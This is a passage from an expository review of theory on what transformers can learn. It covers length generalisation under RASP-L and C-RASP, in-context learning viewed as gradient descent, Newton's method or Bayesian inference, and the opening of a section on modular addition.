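One example is a program that checks whether brackets are balanced, with 7 operations and 9 variables. Suppose the larger network has 7 layers and a width of 512, each weight has 256 possible values, and the small network has a width of 20 (the theorem doesn't specify a constant in this width). Then M is about 370,000, out of about 11 million weights. Reaching an error rate of 1% takes around 200 million examples, which is a lot for checking brackets but not absurd.

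Rizvi-Martel and colleagues assume a training procedure called "guess and check", which draws all the weights at random, tests them on the examples, and starts again if there is a single mistake. For this network, the theorem guarantees only about a 1 in 10⁸⁸⁸⁰⁰⁰ chance of success per guess. Nobody could run this procedure, but the hope is that gradient descent tends to find the same kinds of solution that random guessing eventually would. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues report no experiments to test this. Kövér and colleagues rely on a similar link. The theorem's bound also covers only new inputs from the same distribution as the training examples, so it doesn't address longer strings.

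Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, do analyse gradient descent, at the price of a much smaller network. It has one attention head and a linear output, and it must learn whether a word contains a certain letter without being told which one. For an alphabet of d letters, the network has an attention score αᵢ and an output weight βᵢ for each letter. If γᵢ is the share of attention that goes to letter i, the output is

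Σᵢ βᵢγᵢ − 1

which should be 1 if the letter is present and −1 if it isn't. A solution is easy to write down. The right letter gets an output weight of 2 and a high attention score, and the others get zero for both.

Whether training succeeds can depend on which layer is trained first. If all the output weights start out equal, the output is the same wherever the head attends, so the gradient for attention is zero. After one step on the output weights, the right letter's weight stands out, because that letter is more frequent in words with a positive label. Attending to that letter now reduces the loss. Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that one step on the output, one on attention and then further training of the output solves the task. For any starting output weights, taking a single attention step first and then training the output fails for at least one letter, and so does training either layer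 alone.

When Han and Ghoshdastidar trained both layers together, the output weights also separated before the attention scores, although no schedule imposed that order. Huang and colleagues (2025) had seen attention learn slowly in a similar analysis of parity with a chain of thought, for strings of limited length. The three-phase schedule did better than the alternatives on most of the other tasks that Han and Ghoshdastidar tried. But failure under a bad schedule doesn't show a limit on transformers, since ordinary training updates every layer at each step.

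Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot*, had already proved that such joint training can succeed. Their one-layer transformer receives a sequence of random vectors and a list of positions, and learns to output the average of the vectors at those positions. Its error also goes to zero on longer sequences when the position codes are drawn afresh each time, but in their experiments it didn't when the codes were fixed.

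Both proofs merge the query and key matrices into a single set of weights, and their main theorems use the exact average gradient over all possible inputs instead of batches. Han and Ghoshdastidar also extend their result to a finite sample of about d·log d words. With 26 letters, their network has 52 trainable numbers. It accepts inputs of any length, but long words are so rare in the training distribution that they hardly affect the loss. For example, if the right letter's attention score is 9.25 and the others' scores are zero, a single occurrence among more than about 10,400 other letters gets less than half the attention, and the network gives the wrong answer.

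## Can a theory of what is representable predict what is learned?

The parity example showed that knowing what a transformer can represent isn't enough to predict what it will learn. Several researchers have tried to make better predictions by defining a narrower class of functions, those that transformers can represent easily, and checking whether training succeeds on these and fails on the rest. Their main test is length generalisation, which means staying correct on inputs longer than any in the training data.

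### The RASP-L conjecture

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, conjectured that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs if a task meets three conditions:

1. A single transformer can do the task at every length.
2. A short program in RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP, can do it too.
3. The training data are varied enough that no shorter RASP-L program fits them but fails on longer inputs.

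The intuition is that training tends to find the shortest RASP-L program that fits the data. RASP-L leaves out operations that a transformer can represent but would probably struggle to learn. Its variables hold only small whole numbers, and like RASP, it has no loops. A program can compare two positions or step to the next or previous one, but it can't do other arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

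Zhou and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on seven tasks. They could write short RASP-L programs for four of them, and the transformers generalised on all four:

- Counting from one number to another. After training on sequences of up to 50 numbers, a transformer was nearly perfect at 100.
- Finding the most frequent symbol. After training on up to 10 symbols, median accuracy was still 50% at 60 symbols, with an alphabet of 52.
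- Copying a string of distinct symbols. Training on up to 40 symbols gave perfect copies of 50.
- Sorting. Training on 35 or more symbols gave good results at 50.

The transformers failed on the other three tasks, which were addition, parity and copying strings with repeated symbols. On addition and parity, they did no better than chance once the inputs were five or more symbols longer than in training.

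The two copying tasks show why repetition matters. If every symbol is different, the network can find the symbol it has just written in the original string and copy the one after it. If a symbol occurs several times, this lookup finds several matches, so the network has to keep track of its exact position.

These results support the conjecture less than they seem to, because Zhou and colleagues designed RASP-L to exclude operations that are hard to learn, and earlier work had already found addition and parity difficult. Their other experiments are better evidence because in those they used the conjecture to change what transformers could learn.

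### Changing the task

For addition, Zhou and colleagues labelled the digits, so that 54 + 37 became a5b4 + a3b7. The network could then match digits by their labels instead of calculating positions. Some networks also wrote the answer backwards, starting with the last digit, so that each carry depended only on what came just before. Writing backwards makes the RASP-L program much shorter. On 50-digit problems with the longest possible chain of carries, most networks that wrote backwards were perfect after training on more than 40 digits, while those that wrote forwards didn't generalise at all.

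Forward addition with labels also has a RASP-L program, but a long one. When Zhou and colleagues put more long carries into the training data, networks learned to generalise on this task too. This agrees with the third condition, but it also shows that the conjecture is hard to refute. Nobody has a practical way to find the shortest program that fits a dataset, so if a network fails to generalise, a defender of the conjecture can always say that the data weren't varied enough.

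Networks could learn parity when they wrote down the running parity after each 1, again with labels. After training on strings of up to 40 bits, every network was perfectly accurate on strings of 50. But writing out steps sometimes hurt performance. For the task of finding the most frequent symbol, Zhou and colleagues designed steps that look natural to a person but need a longer RASP-L program than the task itself. Networks that wrote these steps learned more slowly and gave fewer correct final answers, as the conjecture predicts.

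In another test, a network had to output 1 only if all 20 bits of a string were 1. The last five bits were always 1 in training, so a rule that ignored them would have fitted the data. Even so, the network correctly output 0 for every test string whose only 0 was among those five. A one-line RASP-L program can do the task by searching the whole input for a 0, and the program would have to be longer to ignore five positions. A rival theory, that training finds the lowest-degree polynomial that fits the data, wrongly predicts that the network will ignore those bits.

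### C-RASP and its program for majority

Zhou and colleagues never fully formalised RASP-L, so "no short program" only meant that they couldn't write one. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) instead used C-RASP, a counting language from Yang and Chiang, because one can prove that some tasks have no C-RASP program.

A C-RASP program is a fixed list of operations, each of which gives either a truth value or a count at every position i of the input string. Operations that give truth values can check which symbol is at position i, combine earlier truth values with "and" and "not", or compare two counts. Operations that give counts can count the positions up to i where an earlier truth value is true, add or subtract two counts, choose between two counts, or return the constant 1. The program's answer is its last truth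 value at the end of the string.

Huang and colleagues added two kinds of position information. Periodic conditions, such as "i is even", hold at regular intervals. Local conditions restrict a count to positions a fixed, small distance from i, such as the one just before it.

Majority needs three operations and no position information:

```
ones(i)   = number of positions j ≤ i with a 1
zeros(i)  = number of positions j ≤ i with a 0
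answer(i) = ones(i) ≥ zeros(i)
```

On the input 0, 1, 1, the running counts are 0, 1, 2 for ones and 1, 1, 1 for zeros, so the answers are false, true, true, with a tie counting as a majority. A transformer can compute this with one attention head that weights every position so far equally and averages +1 for each 1 and −1 for each 0. The answer is true when the average is at least 0, and this works at any length.

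Counts can also capture some facts about order. To check whether brackets balance, a program marks every position where the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones. It accepts if it has marked no positions and the two totals are equal at the end.

### Why parity has no C-RASP program

When a program without position information reads a string of n ones, every simple count is either 0 or n. A comparison such as 2n ≥ n + 5 is false up to n = 4 and true from then on. A later operation can count the positions where this comparison was true, but that count is n − 4, which is also linear in n. The result of comparing two linear functions eventually stops changing as n grows. However many layers of counting the program has, it therefore gives the same answer for every sufficiently long string of ones, so it cannot compute parity, which changes each time a one is added.

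Periodic conditions can compute parity on a string of ones, because the parity depends only on whether the last position is even. They don't help once there are zeros between the ones. Huang and colleagues choose a number s that is a multiple of every period in the program and larger than every local distance. They put s zeros before each 1 and s − 1 zeros after it. Every 1 then falls at the same point in each period, and no local condition reaches from one 1 to the next. Position information no longer distinguishes the ones, so a program without it could compute parity on a plain string of ones, which the previous argument rules out.

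### A guarantee for an idealised learner

Huang and colleagues proved that a certain learner eventually generalises in length on every task that has a C-RASP program of this kind. For each n, the learner considers transformers that accept inputs of up to n symbols. It keeps those that match the target function on every input of up to n/2 symbols, and chooses one whose complexity score is within 1/n of the lowest possible. The score adds up the number of layers and heads, the precision, the sizes of the weights and some related quantities. It also includes a penalty on attention that depends only on position:

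Σ |p₁ᵀKᵀQpⱼ|²

Here p₁ and pⱼ are position codes, Q and K are a head's query and key matrices, and the sum runs over all layers, heads and positions j. The penalty discourages a head from attending needlessly to distant positions, which could cause errors on inputs longer than any in training.

The theorem gives a length N₀ for each such task. For every n above N₀, the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs of up to n symbols, although it was fitted only to those of up to n/2. The proof converts the transformers into what Huang and colleagues call limit transformers, single networks that work at every length and use position only in periodic and local ways. There are only finitely many limit transformers below any given level of complexity, and each incorrect one makes a mistake at some finite length, so training inputs that are long enough rule out all the incorrect ones.

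This learner differs from gradient descent in several ways:

- It sees every input up to the training length. There are about two quadrillion binary strings of up to 50 bits, and real training uses a tiny sample.
- It always fits those inputs perfectly and gets arbitrarily close to the lowest complexity score as n grows. Gradient descent guarantees neither.
- Ordinary training doesn't minimise this score. Huang and colleagues argue that random starting weights keep the position penalty small in wide networks, which may have a similar effect.
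- It considers only networks whose internal computations stay the same when the input moves along the context window. Training on shifted inputs encourages this but doesn't ensure it.
- Its networks multiply attention scores by the logarithm of the input length and can have perfectly sharp thresholds.

The theorem therefore leaves out the search problem described in the previous section. For example, a C-RASP program can compute the parity of a string's first ten bits by counting to find the first ten positions, then checking whether the number of ones among them is 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9. So the guarantee applies, but gradient descent may still struggle to find the ten bits if the training strings are all long. Abbe and colleagues similarly doubt that a short RASP program makes a task easy to learn, because they expect large, randomly initialised transformers to start with a chaotic mixture of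 many computations.

The theorem also supports weaker conclusions about failure than about success. Huang and colleagues show that when a limit transformer processes the second half of an input, it can use only about C·log N bits of information about the first half, where N is the length of each half and C depends on the network. Copying an arbitrary string of N bits requires all N, so no limit transformer can do it at every length. The same argument rules out addition but not parity, because the parity of the first half is a single bit. Huang and colleagues leave open whether limit transformers can do anything that C-RASP can't. Their proof that parity has no C-RASP program therefore doesn't establish that the idealised learner would fail on it.

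### How well did the predictions match?

Huang and colleagues trained ordinary transformers with gradient descent on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. They used algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages from a 2020 benchmark by Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal.

| Task | C-RASP program | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Yes, without position information | Generalised |
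| Several interleaved majorities | Yes, with periodic conditions | Generalised with position codes |
| Copying distinct symbols | Yes, with local conditions | Generalised with position codes, but not without |
| Copying repeated symbols | None | Failed |
| Addition | None | Failed |
| Parity | None | Failed |
| 13 of the regular languages | Yes | Generalised |
| The other 4 regular languages | None | Failed |

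In one of the four failures, the network had to determine whether the last symbol other than e in a string of a's, b's and e's was a b. A finite-state machine can do this easily, and the task has low sensitivity on most strings, because only changes to the last non-e symbol or the e's after it can alter the answer. But no C-RASP program can do it, and transformers didn't generalise. They did generalise on brackets nested up to 12 deep, even though that language is more complex by dot-depth, a standard measure of complexity for regular languages (12, against 2 for the language they failed on).

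This is a very good match for such a simple criterion, but the test was somewhat lenient. Huang and colleagues tried increasingly complex training settings until one did well at lengths up to 100, already beyond the training range, so the results show that some ordinary setting generalises, not that most do. Many of the outcomes were also known from earlier work, so the theory was partly explaining old results.

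The predictions also depend on the architecture. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) gives programs for copying, parity and addition that repeat a RASP-L step as many times as the input requires. Looped transformers trained with a matching number of steps generalised better than the baselines. The training scored only final answers, but choosing the number of steps gives the network some information about the algorithm. Looping therefore removes one difficulty that parity poses for a transformer with a fixed number of layers.

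### Counting with a chain of thought

A chain of thought is another way to repeat a step. Jiang and colleagues added one to C-RASP to prove that softmax transformers are Turing-complete. They simulated a counter machine rather than a Turing machine. A counter machine has a finite set of states and a few counters that it can increase, decrease and test for zero. With enough counters, it can compute anything a Turing machine can.

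Each token in the chain names the rule the counter machine has just applied. A counter's current value is its starting value plus, for each rule, the change that rule makes multiplied by the number of times the rule appears in the chain. These are exactly the sums C-RASP can compute.

To check whether a string has an even number of a's, for example, a machine can subtract 2 from the count until it reaches 0. With four a's, the count goes 4, 2, 0, and the transformer writes the subtraction token twice and then accepts. With three, the count goes 3, 1, −1, and the transformer rejects the string because no rule applies. So parity has a simple C-RASP program with a chain of thought, although it has none in a single pass.

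This method makes C-RASP Turing-complete for inputs whose symbol counts contain all the relevant information, such as numbers written as rows of a's. It isn't enough for arbitrary inputs, because counting discards too much information about order. No such program can recognise palindromes, which read the same in both directions, even with an unlimited chain of thought.

Jiang and colleagues solve this with extra position information that turns the order of the symbols into a number. At position j, the head's attention scores change for a set of earlier positions given by the binary digits of j after the leftmost 0. In the string aba, the a's are at positions 1 and 3, which the digits 101 encode. The transformer writes filler tokens until it reaches position 21, or 10101 in binary, whose digits after the leftmost 0 are 101. It then has a number that records where the a's are, and it repeats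 the process for b. A counter machine can then do the remaining computation.

The same position codes work for every Turing machine. Jiang and colleagues call them relative, but unlike most relative codes, they don't depend on the distance between two positions. The encoding is also extremely slow, because an input of 100 symbols would need more than 10³⁰ tokens of filler.

They also extended Huang and colleagues' guarantee to chains of thought, with and without these position codes. The idealised learner must now reproduce the counter machine's chain as well as the answer, so the theorem is about trace supervision.

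Jiang and colleagues trained small models from scratch on five arithmetic tasks, including recognising primes and checking multiplications. The training inputs had up to 100 symbols.

| Number format | Up to 100 symbols | 101 to 200 | 201 to 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows of symbols, no position codes | 99.90–100% | 99.96–100% | 99.70–100% |
| Binary, with relative position codes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
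| Binary, without position codes | 64.40–95.00% | 0.02–0.40% | 0% |

These results agree with the theory's predictions about position codes. But they are weak evidence for Turing-completeness, since five decidable tasks at limited lengths don't require a universal computer.

### How long must the training inputs be?

Huang and colleagues prove that N₀ exists but don't say how large it is. It can be large even for a simple task. Suppose the right answer is 1 whenever 1.01 times the number of ones is at least the number of zeros. The shortest strings on which this rule differs from majority have 100 ones and 101 zeros. A learner trained only on strings of up to 200 symbols can't distinguish the two rules. If it is biased toward simpler weights, it will learn majority and make mistakes on longer strings.

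The threshold therefore depends on which simpler rules agree with the target on short inputs, and at what length they stop agreeing. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) addresses how to quantify this threshold. Without a number for the specific task, a failure in practice could mean that the theory is wrong, that gradient descent missed the solution, or that the training inputs were too short.

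### Pretrained language models

Huang and colleagues' theory assumes that a transformer uses learned absolute position codes or none, whereas most current language models use other kinds. Their experiments also start from random weights rather than a pretrained model. Zhou and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which pretrained models struggled to generalise to longer inputs even after fine-tuning on simple algorithmic tasks. Pretraining didn't remove the problem in those models, but this doesn't establish that C-RASP predicts which tasks are affected. Testing that would require comparing tasks with and without C-RASP programs in the same pretrained model.

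### A correct prediction leaves the mechanism open

As with the two procedures for parity, a network's correct answers on majority don't show which method it uses, even if C-RASP predicted that the network would generalise. The network may compare two counts or keep only their difference, and both methods have short C-RASP programs.

Even for the idealised learner, the proof doesn't establish which algorithm a network uses. It rules out a limit transformer only when that transformer gives a wrong output, so different correct algorithms can remain if their complexity scores are close enough. It is even less certain which algorithm gradient descent will find, because gradient descent doesn't minimise that score.

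Zhou and colleagues say that their conjecture is about behaviour, and they don't claim that trained weights resemble a compiled RASP-L program. They found some evidence that their counting models followed the expected algorithm, but it came from examining the models, not from their accuracy on longer inputs. Three years later, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues still described it as an open question whether trained transformers implement simple programs. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), they tried to answer it by extracting programs from the networks.

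## Do language models learn from examples in the prompt by running gradient descent?

A language model can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, such as film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative". Its weights stay the same during this in-context learning, so the learning has to happen in the forward pass. Researchers have claimed that the forward pass runs gradient descent on the examples, which is the best-known case of turning a construction into a claim about trained models.

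*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) gives the construction and compares it with small trained networks. It also proposes that transformers trained to predict the next item in a sequence learn from their context by gradient descent. The evidence is good for small networks trained on regression problems but much weaker for language models.

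### One attention layer as one gradient step

The task is linear regression. The prompt contains N examples, each with an input xᵢ and a label yᵢ, followed by a test input without a label. To fit a linear model y = Wx by gradient descent, one starts with some weights W₀ and measures the loss

L(W) = (1/2N) Σᵢ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

One gradient step with learning rate η changes the weights by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σᵢ (W₀xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢᵀ

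The construction does the same with one layer of linear attention, which leaves out the softmax and uses the raw scores as weights. Each token holds a pair (xⱼ, yⱼ). Written in blocks, with semicolons between the rows, the matrices are

W_K = W_Q = (I, 0; 0, 0)
W_V = (0, 0; W₀, −I)
P = (η/N)·I

The key and query matrices keep the input and erase the label, so the score between two positions is the dot product xᵢ·xⱼ. The value matrix computes the current model's error on an example, W₀xᵢ − yᵢ, and puts it where the label goes. P multiplies the result by η/N. The layer therefore adds this to the label of token j:

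(η/N) Σᵢ (W₀xᵢ − yᵢ)(xᵢ·xⱼ) = −ΔW xⱼ

The network subtracts the change in the linear model's prediction from each label, rather than storing the new weights. This has the same effect on the loss as changing the weights. The test token starts with −W₀x in place of a label and ends with −(W₀ + ΔW)x. Flipping the sign gives the prediction after one gradient step.

Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), which both fit y = 2x, and the test input is 3. With W₀ = 0 and η = 0.2, η/N is 0.1. Gradient descent gives ΔW = 0.1 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 1, so the prediction is 3. In the attention layer, the test token's scores with the two examples are 3 and 6, and the examples' values are −2 and −4. The weighted sum is 3×(−2) + 6×(−4) = −30. Multiplying by 0.1 and flipping the sign gives 3, the same prediction.

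The same layer also changes the example labels from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2. A second copy of the layer uses these new labels and brings the prediction to 4.5, exactly as a second gradient step would. Further layers bring it closer to the right answer, 6. (The test token supplies no key or value, so its unfinished answer doesn't count as an example.)

Akyürek and colleagues published another construction at about the same time. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, they built gradient descent from four operations that a transformer can perform: moving data, multiplying, dividing, and applying a linear map plus a constant. To update the weights on one example (x, y), a network can multiply the weights by x to get a prediction, subtract y, multiply the error by x, and subtract a small multiple of the result from the weights. This takes several layers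 in sequence, including feed-forward ones, and handles the examples one at a time.

### What training finds on regression problems

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on random regression tasks, each with 10 examples and 10-dimensional inputs. They compared it with the construction, set to the learning rate that worked best over 10,000 tasks.

The trained and constructed layers gave almost identical predictions. They also made similar errors when the inputs were larger than in training. A gradient step with a fixed learning rate overshoots on large inputs. In the example above, doubling the inputs and labels would move W from 0 to 4, although the right value is still 2. These shared errors are better evidence that the trained layer runs gradient descent than the matching predictions are, because a network that solved the regression in some other way would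 not be expected to overshoot by the same amount.

The trained weights also matched the constructed ones. The output depends on the matrices only through two products, W_KᵀW_Q and PW_V, and it doesn't change if the first is multiplied by a nonzero number and the second is divided by it. After von Oswald and colleagues corrected for this scaling, the similarity was visible by eye. A network with weights halfway between the trained and constructed ones also had the same loss. For this network, the evidence supports the mechanism claim as well as learnability. The architecture made this easier, since one layer of linear attention can't do much except compute weighted sums of this kind.

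Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues could match them with a variant called GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step:

x ← (I − γXXᵀ)x

Here X is the matrix of all the inputs, and γ is a small number. Suppose XXᵀ has size 4 along one direction and 1 along another, and γ is 0.1. The step multiplies the inputs by 0.6 along the first direction and by 0.9 along the second, so the sizes of XXᵀ become 1.44 and 0.81. Their ratio falls from 4 to about 1.8. Gradient descent is slow when these sizes differ greatly, because it uses the same learning rate in every direction. Bringing them closer together therefore makes the next step more effective.

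The match is less convincing for five-layer networks with separate weights in each layer. GD++ needed a separate η and γ for each layer, and simple rescaling no longer made the trained weights match the constructed ones, so the evidence comes only from comparing predictions. Agreement was also worse in networks with softmax and layer normalisation.

The construction assumes that each token contains both an input and its label. When von Oswald and colleagues put these in separate tokens, a two-layer network took about ten times as long to train, and it matched one gradient step instead of two. Just before the network's loss dropped, the first layer's output at each token began to depend strongly on the next token. This suggests that the first layer learned to copy each label into the token containing its input, so that the second layer could take the gradient step.

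### The learned step is preconditioned

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved which weights minimise the training loss for a single layer of linear attention. Suppose the inputs come from a bell curve with variances λ₁ to λ_d along d perpendicular directions, and each prompt has n examples. The best layer takes one gradient step, but with a separate step size for each direction i:

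1 / ((n + 1)λᵢ/n + Σₖλₖ/n)

This is called preconditioned gradient descent. With 20 examples and variances of 4 and 1, the step sizes are about 0.22 and 0.77. They are equal, as in plain gradient descent, only if the variances are equal. The step sizes depend on the network's training data and stay the same for every prompt.

Ahn and colleagues report that Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) then proved that gradient descent on the layer's weights reaches this optimum. So for one layer of linear attention, there is a learnability theorem as well as a construction.

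The results for deeper networks are less complete. Ahn and colleagues proved that the gradient of the training loss can come arbitrarily close to zero among preconditioned solutions, but they did not prove that these solutions are the best or that training must reach them. When they trained three-layer networks, the weights approached the preconditioned form and stayed far from plain gradient descent. But in the first of these experiments, they fixed most entries of the weight matrices at zero, so the network could only implement some form of preconditioned gradient descent. That experiment shows which of these forms training produces, but it doesn't show that training would produce gradient descent if the network could also learn other algorithms.

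### Do these results carry over to language models?

The networks in these experiments were trained and tested on regression prompts. Language models are trained on ordinary text, most of which doesn't consist of labelled examples followed by a question. Shen and colleagues consider it misleading to use the same name for both kinds of in-context learning, so they distinguish weights that merely exist from weights that pretraining produces. They also complain that nobody offers a way to reach the constructed weights by training. That complaint is too strong for a single layer of linear attention, where training did reach them, but it still holds for language models.

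Shen and colleagues also argue that the weights of real models don't resemble those in the construction, whose key and query matrices contain only zeros and a few ones. In a version of the construction sized for LLaMA, Meta's 2023 language model, they count 4,096 ones in a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192, so more than 99.99% of the entries are zero. LLaMA's own matrices have far fewer entries close to zero.

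This is a weak argument, because rotating the residual stream changes the number of zeros but not what the model does. In two dimensions, rotating by 45 degrees turns the matrix (1, 0; 0, 0) into (½, ½; ½, ½), which has no zeros but performs the same operation in the new coordinates. A fairer test would use something that rotation doesn't change, such as the rank of the product of the key and query matrices. A model could also use only a few of its heads for gradient steps.

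They also object that P contains η/N, so it would have to change with the number of examples, but a model's weights are fixed. The construction as written does have this gap. Softmax attention may partly fill it, because it already averages over the positions it attends to.

### The order of the examples

Full-batch gradient descent adds up the errors on all the examples before each step, so their order makes no difference, but language models do respond to the order of examples in a prompt. Shen and colleagues prompted LLaMA-7B with eight labelled news items in ten different orders and measured how much its output probabilities varied. They also fine-tuned the model on the same items in different orders, using full-batch gradient descent and two common variants, SGD and Adam, that can update the weights after each small batch. The order mattered far more in the prompt than in any of the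 fine-tuning runs.

This is good evidence that in-context learning in LLaMA-7B isn't exactly equivalent to full-batch gradient descent. But it doesn't rule out algorithms that depend on order, such as online gradient descent, which takes a step after each example. Changing the first regression example from (1, 2) to (1, 3) shows the difference, because no single W then fits both examples. A full-batch step gives W = 1.1 in either order. Online gradient descent gives 1.72 if (1, 3) comes first and 1.88 if (2, 4) does.

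Online methods also suit language models better, because their tokens can't attend to later ones. *Beyond the Black Box* describes proofs that, under this restriction, the gradient-descent construction becomes an online method with a step size that never shrinks, so it may not converge to the best solution. The comparison with SGD and Adam doesn't rule out such a method. Shen and colleagues measured fine-tuning at intervals of 20 passes through the examples, and the effect of example order faded as training continued. A model processes the prompt only once.

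### Does a prompt act like fine-tuning?

Dai and colleagues (2023) made a much stronger claim, that in-context learning in language models resembles fine-tuning the model itself. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison on language models with 1.3 billion parameters. They measured whether putting examples in the prompt changes the outputs of the attention layers in the same direction as fine-tuning the model on those examples. A score of 1 means exactly the same direction, and 0 means no relation.

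On one set of film reviews, the trained model scored 0.17, while a model with random weights, which can't learn in context, scored 0.18. The random model also did at least as well on three of the four other datasets. On a second measure, which compares changes in the attention scores, the trained model did better on three of the five datasets. So there may be some real similarity, but the first measure is little evidence of it.

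Deutch and colleagues also point out that a prompt's effect on a layer depends only on earlier layers, while the change fine-tuning makes to a layer also depends on later ones, because the error signal travels backwards from the output. When they used a version of gradient descent that updates each layer using only information available at that layer, the average score on the first measure rose from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low.

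Shen and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting in LLaMA-7B. They fine-tuned either the whole model or the value matrix of one layer on up to eight examples. Fine-tuning usually gave lower accuracy than putting the same examples in the prompt, and it made different words likely than prompting did. On the news items, fine-tuning on eight examples gave 42% accuracy. Reaching 69% took 512 examples, while prompting achieved similar accuracy with far fewer.

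These two studies are strong evidence against the claim by Dai and colleagues. They matter less for the hypothesis of von Oswald and colleagues, in which gradient descent trains a small model within the network's calculations without changing the network's own weights. Shen and colleagues tried to approximate this by fine-tuning single value matrices, but acknowledge that they couldn't search every part of the network that might serve as the small model.

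### Newton's method

Even on regression, gradient descent may be the wrong description of deep transformers. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that they behave more like second-order methods, which use the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. One of these is the iterative Newton's method. With the inputs as the rows of a matrix X, and S = XᵀX, it repeats

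M ← 2M − MSM

so that M approaches the inverse of S, and it uses MXᵀy as the weights. For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), S is 5 and Xᵀy is 10. The table starts both methods at a weight of 1, with η = 0.2 for gradient descent.

| Steps | Gradient descent | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 1.992 |

Gradient descent halves the remaining error at each step. Newton's method squares the error, measured as a fraction of the right answer, so an error of 1/2 falls to 1/4, then 1/16, then 1/256.

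Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on regression with 20-dimensional inputs and up to 40 examples. They then froze it and trained a separate output layer to read a prediction from each of its layers. Between layers 3 and 9, each layer improved the predictions by about as much as three Newton iterations. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match this grew exponentially with depth. When the inputs had 100 times as much variance in some directions as in others, gradient descent took about 2,000 steps, but the transformer still performed about as well as 21 Newton iterations.

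The results make it very unlikely that this network runs plain gradient descent with one step per layer. They don't establish that it uses Newton's method, because BFGS, another second-order method, showed a similar pattern. Fu and colleagues claim only that the network approximates some second-order method. They also construct a transformer that runs Newton's method, but it needs k + 8 layers for k iterations. The trained network's 12 layers would allow only four iterations, so it can't be using that construction. The gradient descent and second-order accounts may also overlap, since Fu and colleagues mention later work by Vladymyrov and colleagues (2024) in which a variant of gradient descent reaches second-order speed.

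### Bayesian averaging

A Bayesian learner considers every task that could have produced the examples, weighs each by how common it is and how well it fits them, and averages their predictions. A network trained only on lines through the origin with slopes of 2 and 5 could infer from the single example (1, 2) that the slope is 2. It could then answer 6 for an input of 3 without approaching that answer in steps. Xie and colleagues (2021) proposed that language models use the examples in a prompt to infer a task from pretraining.

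Akyürek and colleagues tested how trained transformers of different sizes solve regression problems. According to Shen and colleagues, the small ones behaved like gradient descent, while larger ones behaved like the best possible Bayesian predictor.

This doesn't show that the larger networks had stopped using gradient descent. For regression without noise, if the true weights come from a standard bell curve, the Bayesian answer is the set of weights that fits all the examples with the smallest sum of squares. Gradient descent from zero reaches the same weights if it runs long enough and its learning rate isn't too high, and so does Newton's method. The Bayesian account predicts which answer a network should give, but not how the network calculates it.

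### Induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. If "A B" appeared earlier and the latest token is "A", it predicts "B". This needs no regression, but von Oswald and colleagues suggest that it could be a special case of gradient descent in context, because both rely on an earlier layer that copies information between neighbouring tokens.

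Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, tested whether copying is enough. Their prompts mixed random walks from two competing graphs. A random walk moves from point to point along a graph's edges, and a model could predict the next point by copying earlier moves or by working out the graph's structure. For some mixtures, the model's internal states represented both graphs at once, in perpendicular sets of directions, which is hard to explain by copying alone.

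Kowalyshyn and colleagues also changed the model's internal states. Copying late-layer states from one run into another transferred almost all of the preference for one graph. This is weak evidence about the mechanism, because late-layer states largely determine the output however they were produced. In a better test, they pushed the states along a direction that separates the graphs. This moved the predictions as intended, while equally large pushes along control directions did not. They conclude that structure inference and induction heads probably work in parallel, though both results bear more directly on structure inference.

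### Where the question stands in 2026

Researchers haven't settled how in-context learning works. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes its internal machinery as actively debated and notes that much of the evidence comes from simple or artificial settings. *Context Collapse* (2026) still adopts the gradient-descent account, though it considers other perspectives useful.

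None of the experiments above directly tests whether a few layers of a language model run gradient steps on a small hidden model. To test this directly, researchers would have to locate the hidden model's weights in the language model's internal states, change them during a forward pass, and check whether the language model's answer changes as gradient descent predicts.

In *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) consider prompts that contain a model's earlier attempts and their scores. They prove that attention can combine these attempts much as REINFORCE does, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that gives more weight to outputs with higher rewards. The correspondence is exact only under simplifying conditions, and they treat how well it holds in practice as an empirical question.

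## Can trained models reach the same answers by different mechanisms?

Gradient descent, Newton's method and Bayesian averaging can all reach the same answer to a regression problem, so a researcher can't tell from the answer alone which one a network used. Addition is a simpler example of the same problem. Researchers have analyzed many networks that add numbers almost perfectly and have described several mechanisms, though they disagree about how different some of these are.

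### Adding on a clock face

Most of this work is on modular addition, where a network gets two numbers, a and b, and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number n. On a clock face, n is 12, so 8 + 7 gives 3. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer does this for n = 113 after being trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

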